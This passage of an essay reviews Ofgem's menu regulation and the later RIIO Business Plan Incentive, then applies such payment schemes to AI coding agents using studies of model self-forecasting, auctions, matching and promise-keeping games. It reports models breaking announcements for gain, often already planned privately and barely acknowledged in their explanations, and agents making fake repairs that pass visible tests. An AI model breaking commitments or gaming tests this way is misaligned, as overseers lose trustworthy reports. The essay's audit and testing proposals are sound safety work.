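Ofgem could have made the company's share fall more steeply. One version in its 2018 slides doubled the rate, so a 20-point misstatement would have cost the company 2 points instead of 1. But the share can't sensibly go above 100% or below zero, and in that version it already ranged from 80% for a forecast of 70 to 20% for a forecast of 130. Companies with high forecasts would have had little reason to save money. Frontier Economics also warned that steeper menus expose companies to larger losses from honest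 forecasting errors.

### The benchmark and the companies' influence on it

In each row, the honest forecast is best only if the company treats the benchmark as fixed. Suppose Ofgem's benchmark is £1 billion and the company expects to spend that amount. If the benchmark rises by 1%, the company gains about £6 million even if it forecasts honestly, which is more than twice what it loses by overstating its costs by ten points. An overstatement of that size is therefore profitable if it raises the benchmark by as little as 0.4%.

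Companies had several opportunities to move the benchmark. According to Frontier Economics, British price reviews involved repeated exchanges between companies and the regulator, which found it difficult to make sound estimates without looking at the companies' own figures. A company could submit a high forecast in the first round to raise the benchmark, then choose the best position on the menu in the last round. Even if the final forecast was honest, the benchmark would already include part of the earlier exaggeration.

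Oxera's *Menu regulation* describes the same danger in a proposal by Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. Ofwat planned to base the benchmark for spending on improvements partly on the companies' first business plans, which gave the companies a reason to inflate those plans. Frontier Economics recommends that a regulator make its estimates independently and limit later revisions. But this gives a company with new and accurate information less chance to correct a mistaken benchmark.

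Ofgem can also underestimate the work. A company that really needs 110 then loses 4.1% of the benchmark, even if its forecast is perfect. Frontier Economics adds that the menu may tempt a regulator to set the benchmark too low. A company whose bad forecast happens to match the regulator's can do well at first.

In the review for 2015 to 2023, Ofgem changed the menu after the companies had submitted their plans. Originally, a company would have broken even if it forecast and spent exactly the benchmark. Ofgem then lowered its cost estimates to reflect slower growth in input prices and savings from smart grids. That left all five remaining company groups above their benchmarks, so none would have received an opening reward. Ofgem moved the break-even point from 100% of the benchmark to 102.9%.

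This amounted to adding 1.7 to every cell. The five groups' benchmarks totalled about £16.8 billion in the draft decision, and 1.7% of that is close to the £290 million that Ofgem gave as the potential cost to consumers. Adding the same amount to every cell doesn't change which forecast pays best, and it couldn't improve forecasts that Ofgem had already received.

British Gas, which buys network services as an energy supplier, appealed. It argued that later changes like this would weaken companies' incentives in future reviews. Ofgem replied that its credibility would suffer if it left every company without a reward after unexpectedly tightening the benchmark. The Competition and Markets Authority, which heard the appeal, accepted that Ofgem could adjust the menu in these circumstances. It considered the size of the change separately and set out a remedy under that part of the appeal.

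Both sides had a valid point about incentives. Forecasting honestly is risky for companies if the regulator never corrects for its own late changes. But if the regulator relaxes the menu when every forecast is high, companies have a reason to forecast high together next time.

### Did the menu improve forecasts?

Frontier Economics compared the first two electricity distribution periods in which Ofgem used a menu. Companies' forecasts were up to 35% above Ofgem's in the first period, but the largest gap fell to about 12% in the second, when two companies forecast less than Ofgem did. Frontier also reports anecdotal evidence that companies put more effort into their forecasts.

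The narrower gap is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the companies became more honest, because Ofgem's estimates may have moved towards theirs. Companies also continued to spend less than their allowances, by up to 18% in the first period. Several appeared to underspend by more in the second, though Frontier had only one year of spending data for it. Spending figures alone can't show whether companies became more efficient, as the menu was meant to encourage, or had inflated their forecasts.

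By 2018 Ofgem had data from the next round of price controls, and the results were less encouraging. Its workshop slides show forecasts up to 23% above what companies were expected to spend by the end of the period. Ofgem acknowledged that efficiency and better service could explain some of the difference. But the forecasts had been systematically too high, and an honest forecaster should err in both directions. This led Ofgem to reconsider the IQI.

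It also reconsidered fast-tracking, a separate reward for companies whose plans were good enough to accept early. In the 2015 review, fast-tracked electricity companies received 2.5% of their total spending upfront and a 70% share of later savings. For a company with £1 billion of spending, the upfront payment alone was £25 million, ten times what it would lose on the menu by misstating its costs by ten points. A company that might win this reward therefore had a strong reason to make its plan look attractive, whatever the menu rewarded.

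The IQI was also hard to follow. The allowance rose by a quarter of any increase in the forecast, which encouraged exaggeration, so the opening payment had to cancel that effect. In its slides, Ofgem showed that a fixed allowance with different opening payments could produce the same final totals, and described this as a way to avoid "misunderstandings and confusion". Ofgem made the problem worse by introducing the first menu after companies had made their initial forecasts. In later reviews it still settled the exact figures late, so companies knew that accuracy would earn them something but not how much.

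The formula's central property was sound, because companies earned the most by being honest for any fixed benchmark. But the rewards were weak because they were poorly calibrated, and companies could influence the benchmark even though the formula depended on it being fixed. Ofgem also made announcements and changes late, and the design was needlessly complicated.

### What Ofgem uses now

For the price controls that began in 2021, Ofgem replaced the menu with the Business Plan Incentive. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Consultation* (2023) describes its four stages. First, Ofgem penalised companies 0.5% of total spending for incomplete or poor plans. Second, it rewarded proposals that offered customers something beyond normal service. Third, it removed poorly justified costs from the allowance and charged a penalty of 10% of their value. Fourth, it rewarded companies that forecast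 costs below its benchmark, where it had a reliable one. The total reward or penalty could not exceed 2% of a company's allowed spending.

Ofgem also changed how it set a company's share of savings. The share had depended on which option the company chose from a menu. Now it was a weighted average of 50% for costs that Ofgem could estimate with high confidence and 15% for other costs. National Grid's electricity transmission company had a share of 33%, which implies that Ofgem had high confidence in its estimates for about half of the company's costs.

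This made the quality of the checks more important. Suppose a company with a 33% share adds £10 million of unnecessary costs to its plan. If Ofgem misses them, the company doesn't spend the money and keeps £3.3 million. If Ofgem finds them, it removes them and charges a £1 million penalty. The company gains on average unless Ofgem finds such costs at least 77% of the time.

The reward for low forecasts was also a weak incentive. Suppose the benchmark is £100 million, and the company expects to spend £95 million and keeps half of any underspend. If it forecasts £95 million, Ofgem lowers its allowance to that amount and, assuming the reward equals the company's share of the reduction, pays it £2.5 million. If it says nothing and spends £95 million, it keeps half of the £5 million saving, which is also £2.5 million. The company therefore earns the same either way, and an honest forecast only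 gets it the money sooner.

National Grid's electricity transmission company paid a penalty of £64.1 million, while SHET, a transmission company in the north of Scotland, received £21.8 million. Two gas distribution companies received neither a reward nor a penalty. In transmission and gas distribution, only 3% of the proposals for better service earned a reward. Companies and consumer groups told Ofgem that the incentive encouraged ambitious, well-justified plans but was subjective, complex and opaque. Ofgem concluded that the incentive had benefited consumers overall, but it based this judgement on experience and feedback, without a comparison group.

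Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025) cover electricity transmission, gas transmission and gas distribution from April 2026 to March 2031. Ofgem kept both a Business Plan Incentive and a mechanism for sharing savings (*RIIO 3 Final Determinations overview*, 2025). Oxera (2025) reports that the company's share of savings stays at 39% in gas transmission and 50% in gas distribution. The next price control for electricity distribution begins in 2028.

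Companies gain or lose only modest amounts for the quality of their plans. According to Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, the Business Plan Incentive changed companies' returns on equity by between −11.8 and 11.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and six of the eight companies gained. Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending that companies had requested, up from 74% in its draft decision. According to the law firm Ashurst, Ofgem bases these allowances on its estimate of what a notional efficient company would need. A company can still argue for a higher estimate, but it can no longer choose from a menu that links its forecast to its share of the savings.

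## Applying the schemes to AI agents

A company that runs a power network knows more about its costs than Ofgem does, and Ofgem designed its menu to get the company to reveal what it knows. An AI agent may have less to reveal, because it may not know what it can deliver.

### What agents know about their own ability

Fradkin and Krishnan tested six models on 93 faults from established open-source programs. Before each repair attempt, they gave the model a description of the fault and the commands that would check the repair, and had it estimate its chance of succeeding in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use.

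| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

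The models succeeded at similar rates, between 75% and 81%, but their average forecasts of success ranged from 61% to 93%. They were worse at predicting how much computation they would use. Gemini used 31 times as many tokens as it had forecast.

A model's forecasts can be accurate on average without distinguishing easy faults from hard ones. For example, a model that forecasts an 80% chance of success for every fault will look well calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time. Only the two Claude models had better Brier scores than a constant forecast like this, and the better of them, Opus, improved on it by just 6%.

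The models might forecast better with a clearer question and a reason to take care. The prompt didn't mention payment, and it referred to "one attempt", although the models could test and revise their code in the runs that determined actual success. On a subset of 50 faults, GPT-5.2 repaired 37 (74%) when it could test and revise, but only 24 (48%) when each attempt was a single untested patch. Its average forecast of 63% lies between those rates, so it may partly have misjudged the conditions rather than its skill. The six models also date from 2025, and newer ones may predict their own success more accurately.

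In a further run on the same 50 faults, GPT-5.2 used OpenAI's Codex coding tool and had twice the time limit. It repaired 35, but used 321 million tokens instead of 4.4 million. The software company therefore has to tell the agent which tools and how much computing it will have before asking for a promise. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest having agents state their chances of success at several budgets, so that the buyer can choose one.

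### What poor forecasts do to bids

Fradkin and Krishnan also simulated what would happen if the models had to bid for the work. In each simulated auction, the buyer draws a maximum price at random between zero and $1. A model whose bid is low enough gets the job at that maximum price, which it receives only if it succeeds. If it fails, it pays $2. With p as its stated chance of success and c as its token cost, it breaks even on average at a bid of

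[c + 2(1 − p)]/p

The researchers calculated each bid from the model's earlier forecast, so the models didn't choose their own. Ignoring token costs, a stated chance of 93% gives a bid of about 15 cents. A stated chance of 63% gives $1.17, which is more than the buyer ever pays. Gemini won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%, although both repaired the same share of the faults. GPT-5.2's actual success rate would have given a bid of about 48 cents.

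Gemini also had the highest reported profit, about 30 cents per task. That figure is hard to reconcile with a $2 charge for every actual failure. If Gemini bid 15 cents each time, the prices it received would average about 58 cents. With a failure rate of 19.4%, it would then earn only about 8 cents per job before token costs. The simulation seems to have calculated profit by subtracting the bid from the price after each success, which charges a model for the failures it expected instead of the ones it had. An overconfident model would therefore win most of the work but earn much less from it than the simulation suggests.

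The researchers then showed each model how often it had succeeded on the other faults, how confident it had been and how far it had underestimated its token use. The average stated chance rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79%. The average Brier penalty fell from 0.184 to 0.169, but always saying 79% would have scored about 0.166. Average profit in the simulated auctions fell slightly, from 8.5 cents to 8.2. This information corrected the models' general optimism or pessimism but did little to help them recognise the hard faults.

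Under a Weitzman scheme, an agent can keep 80% of its promises by promising 68 repairs every week. The company could work out that number itself from past results, so it needs the agent's promise only if the agent can tell when a week will be unusually good or bad.

### Whether the agent knows more than the company

In the budgeting experiment by Chow, Cooper and Waller, truth-inducing pay reduced slack only when subordinates knew something their superiors didn't. With AI agents, a company can often run the same model itself and count its successes, so there may be no private information to reveal. Fradkin and Krishnan reply that nobody can fully predict a model's success on a particular task from general knowledge of the model, and that an outside vendor also knows about its own tools and prompts. Both points are reasonable, but they show only that private information could exist, and the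 agent must also be able to report it.

A live trial on 50 of the faults gave little sign that it could. Models submitted a price and a chance of success for each fault, and a program assigned the work to the bidder with the best score. The six models repaired 23 faults under this market, and 27 when GPT-5.2-pro read the tasks and assigned the work directly. They repaired 28 when they saw their own records before bidding. But they had repaired 29 in an earlier run of the original market, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

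Like a Weitzman scheme, the trial's bidding rule penalized failure more heavily when the bidder had stated a higher chance of success. The penalty was 40% larger after stating 90% than after stating 50%. But a success earned the bidder its asking price, whatever chance it had stated. Stating a high chance could help it win the job, but once it had the job, it would always have been better off having stated a lower one. The combined score from pass/fail jobs, 2qx − q², corrects this by also paying more for a success when the stated chance is higher.

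### Payment rules described in a prompt

An agent that forecasts well still has to understand what the payment rule rewards. The tips and threats that Meincke and colleagues tried were too vague to test this. Auctions allow a more precise test because economists have worked out how a bidder should bid under each auction rule.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had each language model bid against two others for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each bidder. They mainly used a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, since bidding less can lose the auction but can't lower the price. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it has to bid below the item's value to make a profit. With three bidders, the standard solution here is to bid two thirds of the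 value. In a third-price auction, the winner pays the third-highest bid, and the standard solution is to bid above the value.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, bid an average of 82% of the value in first-price auctions and 88% in each of the other two auction types. Under each of the three rules, it stated in 60% to 68% of its written plans that it intended to bid below the value. A software agent that behaved like this would promise about the same number of repairs whether the penalty for each missing repair was 1.5 points or 5.5.

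Newer models did far better when the second-price rule was worded in the usual way. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid within a few cents of the value on average. Zhu and colleagues then described the same rule as a "price to win" set by the highest bid from anyone else. Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70 and Gemini's to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. Sonnet 5 often worked out the correct bid for a first-price auction instead. A company using a Weitzman scheme could run into the same problem if it tested one description of the formula and later rewrote it.

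The researchers also tried giving explanations to four older models. Explaining what happens if the bidder wins or loses, and that the bid doesn't determine the payment, reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.29. A shorter explanation of the same point reduced it to $1.95. But asking the models to consider what the other bidders would do increased the error, as did telling them to be averse to risk, even though a cautious bidder has no reason to bid lower in a second-price auction. The two improvements are somewhat uncertain because they narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the 20 interventions tested.

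For the software agent, the corresponding explanation would be that promising one more repair gains half a point if the agent completes the repair and loses two points if it doesn't. The company should judge the agent's understanding by its promises, not by how it explains them. In the auctions, the explanations that improved the models' bids didn't lead them to state the rule correctly more often, and a prompt that got them to write much more about worst cases had no clear effect on their bids.

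Matching experiments offer more encouraging evidence that models adapt to rules. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rank five companies or schools on behalf of applicants, then used a procedure to assign places from the rankings. Under one procedure, deferred acceptance, being turned down by its first choice doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at its second, so it should rank honestly. Under the Boston procedure, the second choice may already be full when the first turns the applicant down, so an applicant can gain by listing a safer option first.

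The models reported honestly almost every time under deferred acceptance in most conditions, but often misreported under the Boston procedure. They received a description of each procedure but no advice about honesty. Their behaviour depended on the rule, unlike GPT-4o's in the auctions. The one clear exception was Gemini under a third procedure, top trading cycles, where its honesty rate was mostly between 70% and 90% even though honesty is also the best choice. Across all the procedures, applicants ranked honestly slightly less often in a job market (58% of the time) than for school places (62%), although the underlying problem was the same.

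The auctions and matching procedures are standard examples in economics, so the models may have learned about them in training. They are less likely to recognise a company's own formula for paying for repairs. Both experiments also gave the models the exact value of each outcome to them. Under a Weitzman scheme, the agent first has to estimate how many faults it will fix, and the models in MarketBench had trouble making this kind of estimate.

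### Announcements that agents make and break

An agent can fail to keep a promise because it can't do the work or because it chooses to do something else. MarketBench measured the first kind of failure. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the second by giving nine models a chance to go back on a public announcement in six simple games.

In one game, five diners agree to split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives the diner $5 worth of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. The researchers told a model that it had announced it would order the cheap dish, told it what the others had announced, and asked for its actual order. If it switches to the expensive dish, it gets an extra $5 of enjoyment but pays only a fifth of the extra $6, so it gains $3.80 while the other four together pay $4.80 more.

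Across all the games, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of cases. Qwen3-30B did so least often, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash most often, at 68.2%. Models broke their announcements 73% of the time when they could benefit without harming the group, compared with 38% when their gain would harm the group.

These figures show that a company can't count on the word "announced" alone to hold an agent to a plan, but agents might break the promises in a Weitzman scheme at a different rate. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises of their own. The prompt told them to maximise their payoff, and breaking an announcement had no penalty. At the dinner, any penalty above $3.80 would have made the cheap dish the more profitable order.

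The models also gave little warning in their explanations. Another AI model graded 20,428 of the explanations that accompanied broken announcements. For most of the nine models, the majority of these explanations barely acknowledged that the action differed from the announcement. A company that searched an agent's reasoning for signs of deliberate deceit would miss most of these cases, but it would find them if it counted the repairs promised and delivered.

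A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the agents make their own announcements. Groups of five played the same games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on whichever member makes the least effort, but it broke 62% in a game where one agent has to volunteer to bear a cost for the others.

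In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, they had already written the break into their private plans more than 90% of the time. In those cases, the agents hadn't changed their minds after hearing from the others. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will keep a promise just because the agent wrote it.

A high rate of broken announcements isn't always harmful. In the dinner game, agents running on Llama 4 Maverick usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. They broke 98% of their announcements but earned about $3 each, close to the best result the group could reach. Agents running on GPT-5.2 broke nearly as many but earned $2 each, because they all ordered the expensive dish. For the same reason, the software company should record the direction and size of each error. An agent that promises 60 repairs and makes 80 has a larger error than one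 that promises 68 and makes 62, but it causes the second coding agent less trouble.

Mixing models also caused a problem because some treated announcements as commitments and others as nonbinding talk. The resulting differences in earnings lasted through all ten rounds. If the software company's second agent takes every promise literally, it could keep building on work that the first agent never planned to do. A penalty for missing repairs gives the first agent a reason to take its promise seriously, but the second agent still needs information about how reliable that promise is.

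### Training on the payment rule

An agent doesn't need to understand the formula to be trained on it. The best evidence for this approach comes from Damani and colleagues, who trained question-answering models on the combined score. They report that the models' confidence became much more accurate without any loss in correct answers, even on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. Training on correctness alone made the stated confidence less accurate.

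A promise of repairs is harder to get right. The models in that work could reason their way to an answer before stating their confidence in it, but the software agent must promise on Monday, before it has done the repairs. Fradkin and Krishnan also distinguish judging a finished answer from forecasting a task, and they call for training aimed directly at self-assessment. Damani's results make such training look promising, but they don't establish that it will work for a week of repairs.

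Training on the Weitzman formula could also take many episodes, because luck affects pay much more than small changes in the promise do. With coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 3, promising 80 repairs instead of 68 lowers average pay by 4.5 points. But pay typically varies from week to week by about 10 points at a promise of 68 and 21 at a promise of 80. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, a developer would need about 210 episodes at each promise. Detecting the half-point difference between promises of 68 and 72 would take more than 8,000 episodes at each.

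Comparing promises takes fewer episodes if the promise doesn't affect the work. After the agent fixes 75 faults, the training program can calculate what every other promise would have earned that week. Comparing promises of 68 and 72 on the same results takes about 540 episodes. But if the agent works harder to keep a high promise, a different promise would have changed the result, and this method gives the wrong answer.

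### Deciding how to count cheating

Training on the formula also makes the agent better at anything else that raises its pay, including making fake repairs that pass the tests. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted its cheating.

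Suppose the software agent promises 68 repairs and 70 pass the tests, but an inspection finds that six are fake. The company could respond in several ways, and its choice can change both the agent's pay and the agent's record.

| How the company counts the week | Result | Promise | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes count as repairs | 70 | Kept | 69 |
| Fakes count as missing repairs | 64 | Broken | 56 |
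| Any fake voids the whole week's work | 0 | Broken | −136 |
| The company discards the week | None | Not recorded | 0 |

Counting the fakes as repairs rewards cheating. Voiding the whole week strongly deters it, but an honest agent would lose more than 200 points over one mistaken finding. Discarding the week can badly distort the record. If the agent cheats only in the 20% of weeks when it would otherwise fall short, and the company discards all of those weeks, the agent will appear to keep every promise. Counting the fakes as missing repairs gives the most accurate record. The company can add a fine if an audit is likely to miss some fakes.

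The company also has to check results with something the agent can't see or change. In MarketBench, the models could read the commands used to check their repairs. That's reasonable when they are only making forecasts, but an agent paid by the repair could write code that satisfies those commands and nothing else. Engineers could keep a second set of tests on a separate machine and inspect a random sample of repairs by hand. If 5% of the repairs are fake, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one fake. A vendor's own judge, like the AI model Zendesk uses to decide which of its cases count as resolved, is less useful here.

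### Testing the scheme before using it

None of these experiments paid an agent by Weitzman's formula, so a company that wants to use the formula should test it first. It could collect several dozen lists of faults whose repairs are too recent to be in the model's training data. It should then run many copies of the agent on each list, with the same tools and computing budget, and without asking for a promise. The actual spread of results on each list gives the quantile that a well-informed agent should promise.

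Fresh copies of the agent would then make promises on the same lists under different coefficients. The table shows the predictions for a list where every result from 60 to 100 repairs is equally likely.

| α | β | γ | Predicted reliability | Predicted promise | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 80% | 68 | |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% | 80 | Lower γ |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 90% | 64 | Higher γ |
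| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 60% | 76 | Higher β |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 91% | 64 | Higher α |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 80% | 68 | One point added to each |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.4 | 80% | 68 | Smaller penalties for error |

The pattern of promises helps show why an agent failed. An agent that promises 90, 78 and 74 as γ rises from 1.5 to 3 to 5.5 is responding correctly to the formula but expects to fix ten more faults than it will. Showing it its record may be enough to correct this. An agent that promises 75 every time is ignoring the formula or doesn't understand it, and needs a better explanation or training. If the promises change between the first row and the last two, something other than the reliability is influencing the agent. The company should also repeat the test with the formula in different words, given what happened to Sonnet 5.

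An agent might change its promise because it cares about points, or because it infers from a high γ that missing repairs do a lot of damage. To separate the two effects, the company can tell some copies of the agent how much a missing repair hurts the release team, without offering any points. It can ask other copies for the number of repairs they will reach with 80% probability. If this plain request works as well as the formula, the company can leave the formula out of the prompt.

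The company needs enough promises to measure reliability. An agent with a true rate of 80% will usually keep between 72% and 88% of 100 promises. With 50 promises, the range is about 69% to 91%, too wide to distinguish an 80% target from a 90% one. Each promise should come from a separate run, and the company should spread the promises across many lists, because an agent that misjudges one list will probably misjudge it every time.

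Next, the company should check whether promises affect the work. In some runs it can assign the agent a promise at random, instead of letting it choose one, and compare results. If agents assigned a promise of 80 deliver more than those assigned 60, the promise has either changed their effort or led them to fake repairs, and the hidden tests can show which. If results cluster at the assigned number, the agents are stopping when they reach it.

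The test needs more than one round because an agent's behavior can change between rounds. In the repeated dinner game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. In the volunteering game, the share of announcements GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10% in the first round to more than 30% by the fifth. The company could run the test for ten simulated weeks and tell the agent each Friday what it earned. In some runs, the company should raise the tentative target after good results to see whether the agent begins to hold back.

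If the agent responds poorly to prompts, the company can train a copy on the formula and put it through the same test, using lists from programs it wasn't trained on. All pay in the test and all rewards in training should depend on the audited results.

The last alternative is to do without a promise, using past results to predict the number of repairs and paying the agent a flat rate for each. With the earlier values of $100 for a promised repair, $30 for an unexpected one and $250 for a missing one, planning for the same 73 repairs every week is worth an average of $7,045. If the agent can tell on Monday whether the week will fall in the upper or lower half of the range, and adjusts its promise accordingly, the average rises to about $7,520. The agent's knowledge is worth about $480 a week, so the company should adopt the scheme if the payments and audits cost less than that. If the agent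 can't tell which half the week will fall in, the company learns nothing from the promise that it couldn't learn from its own records.
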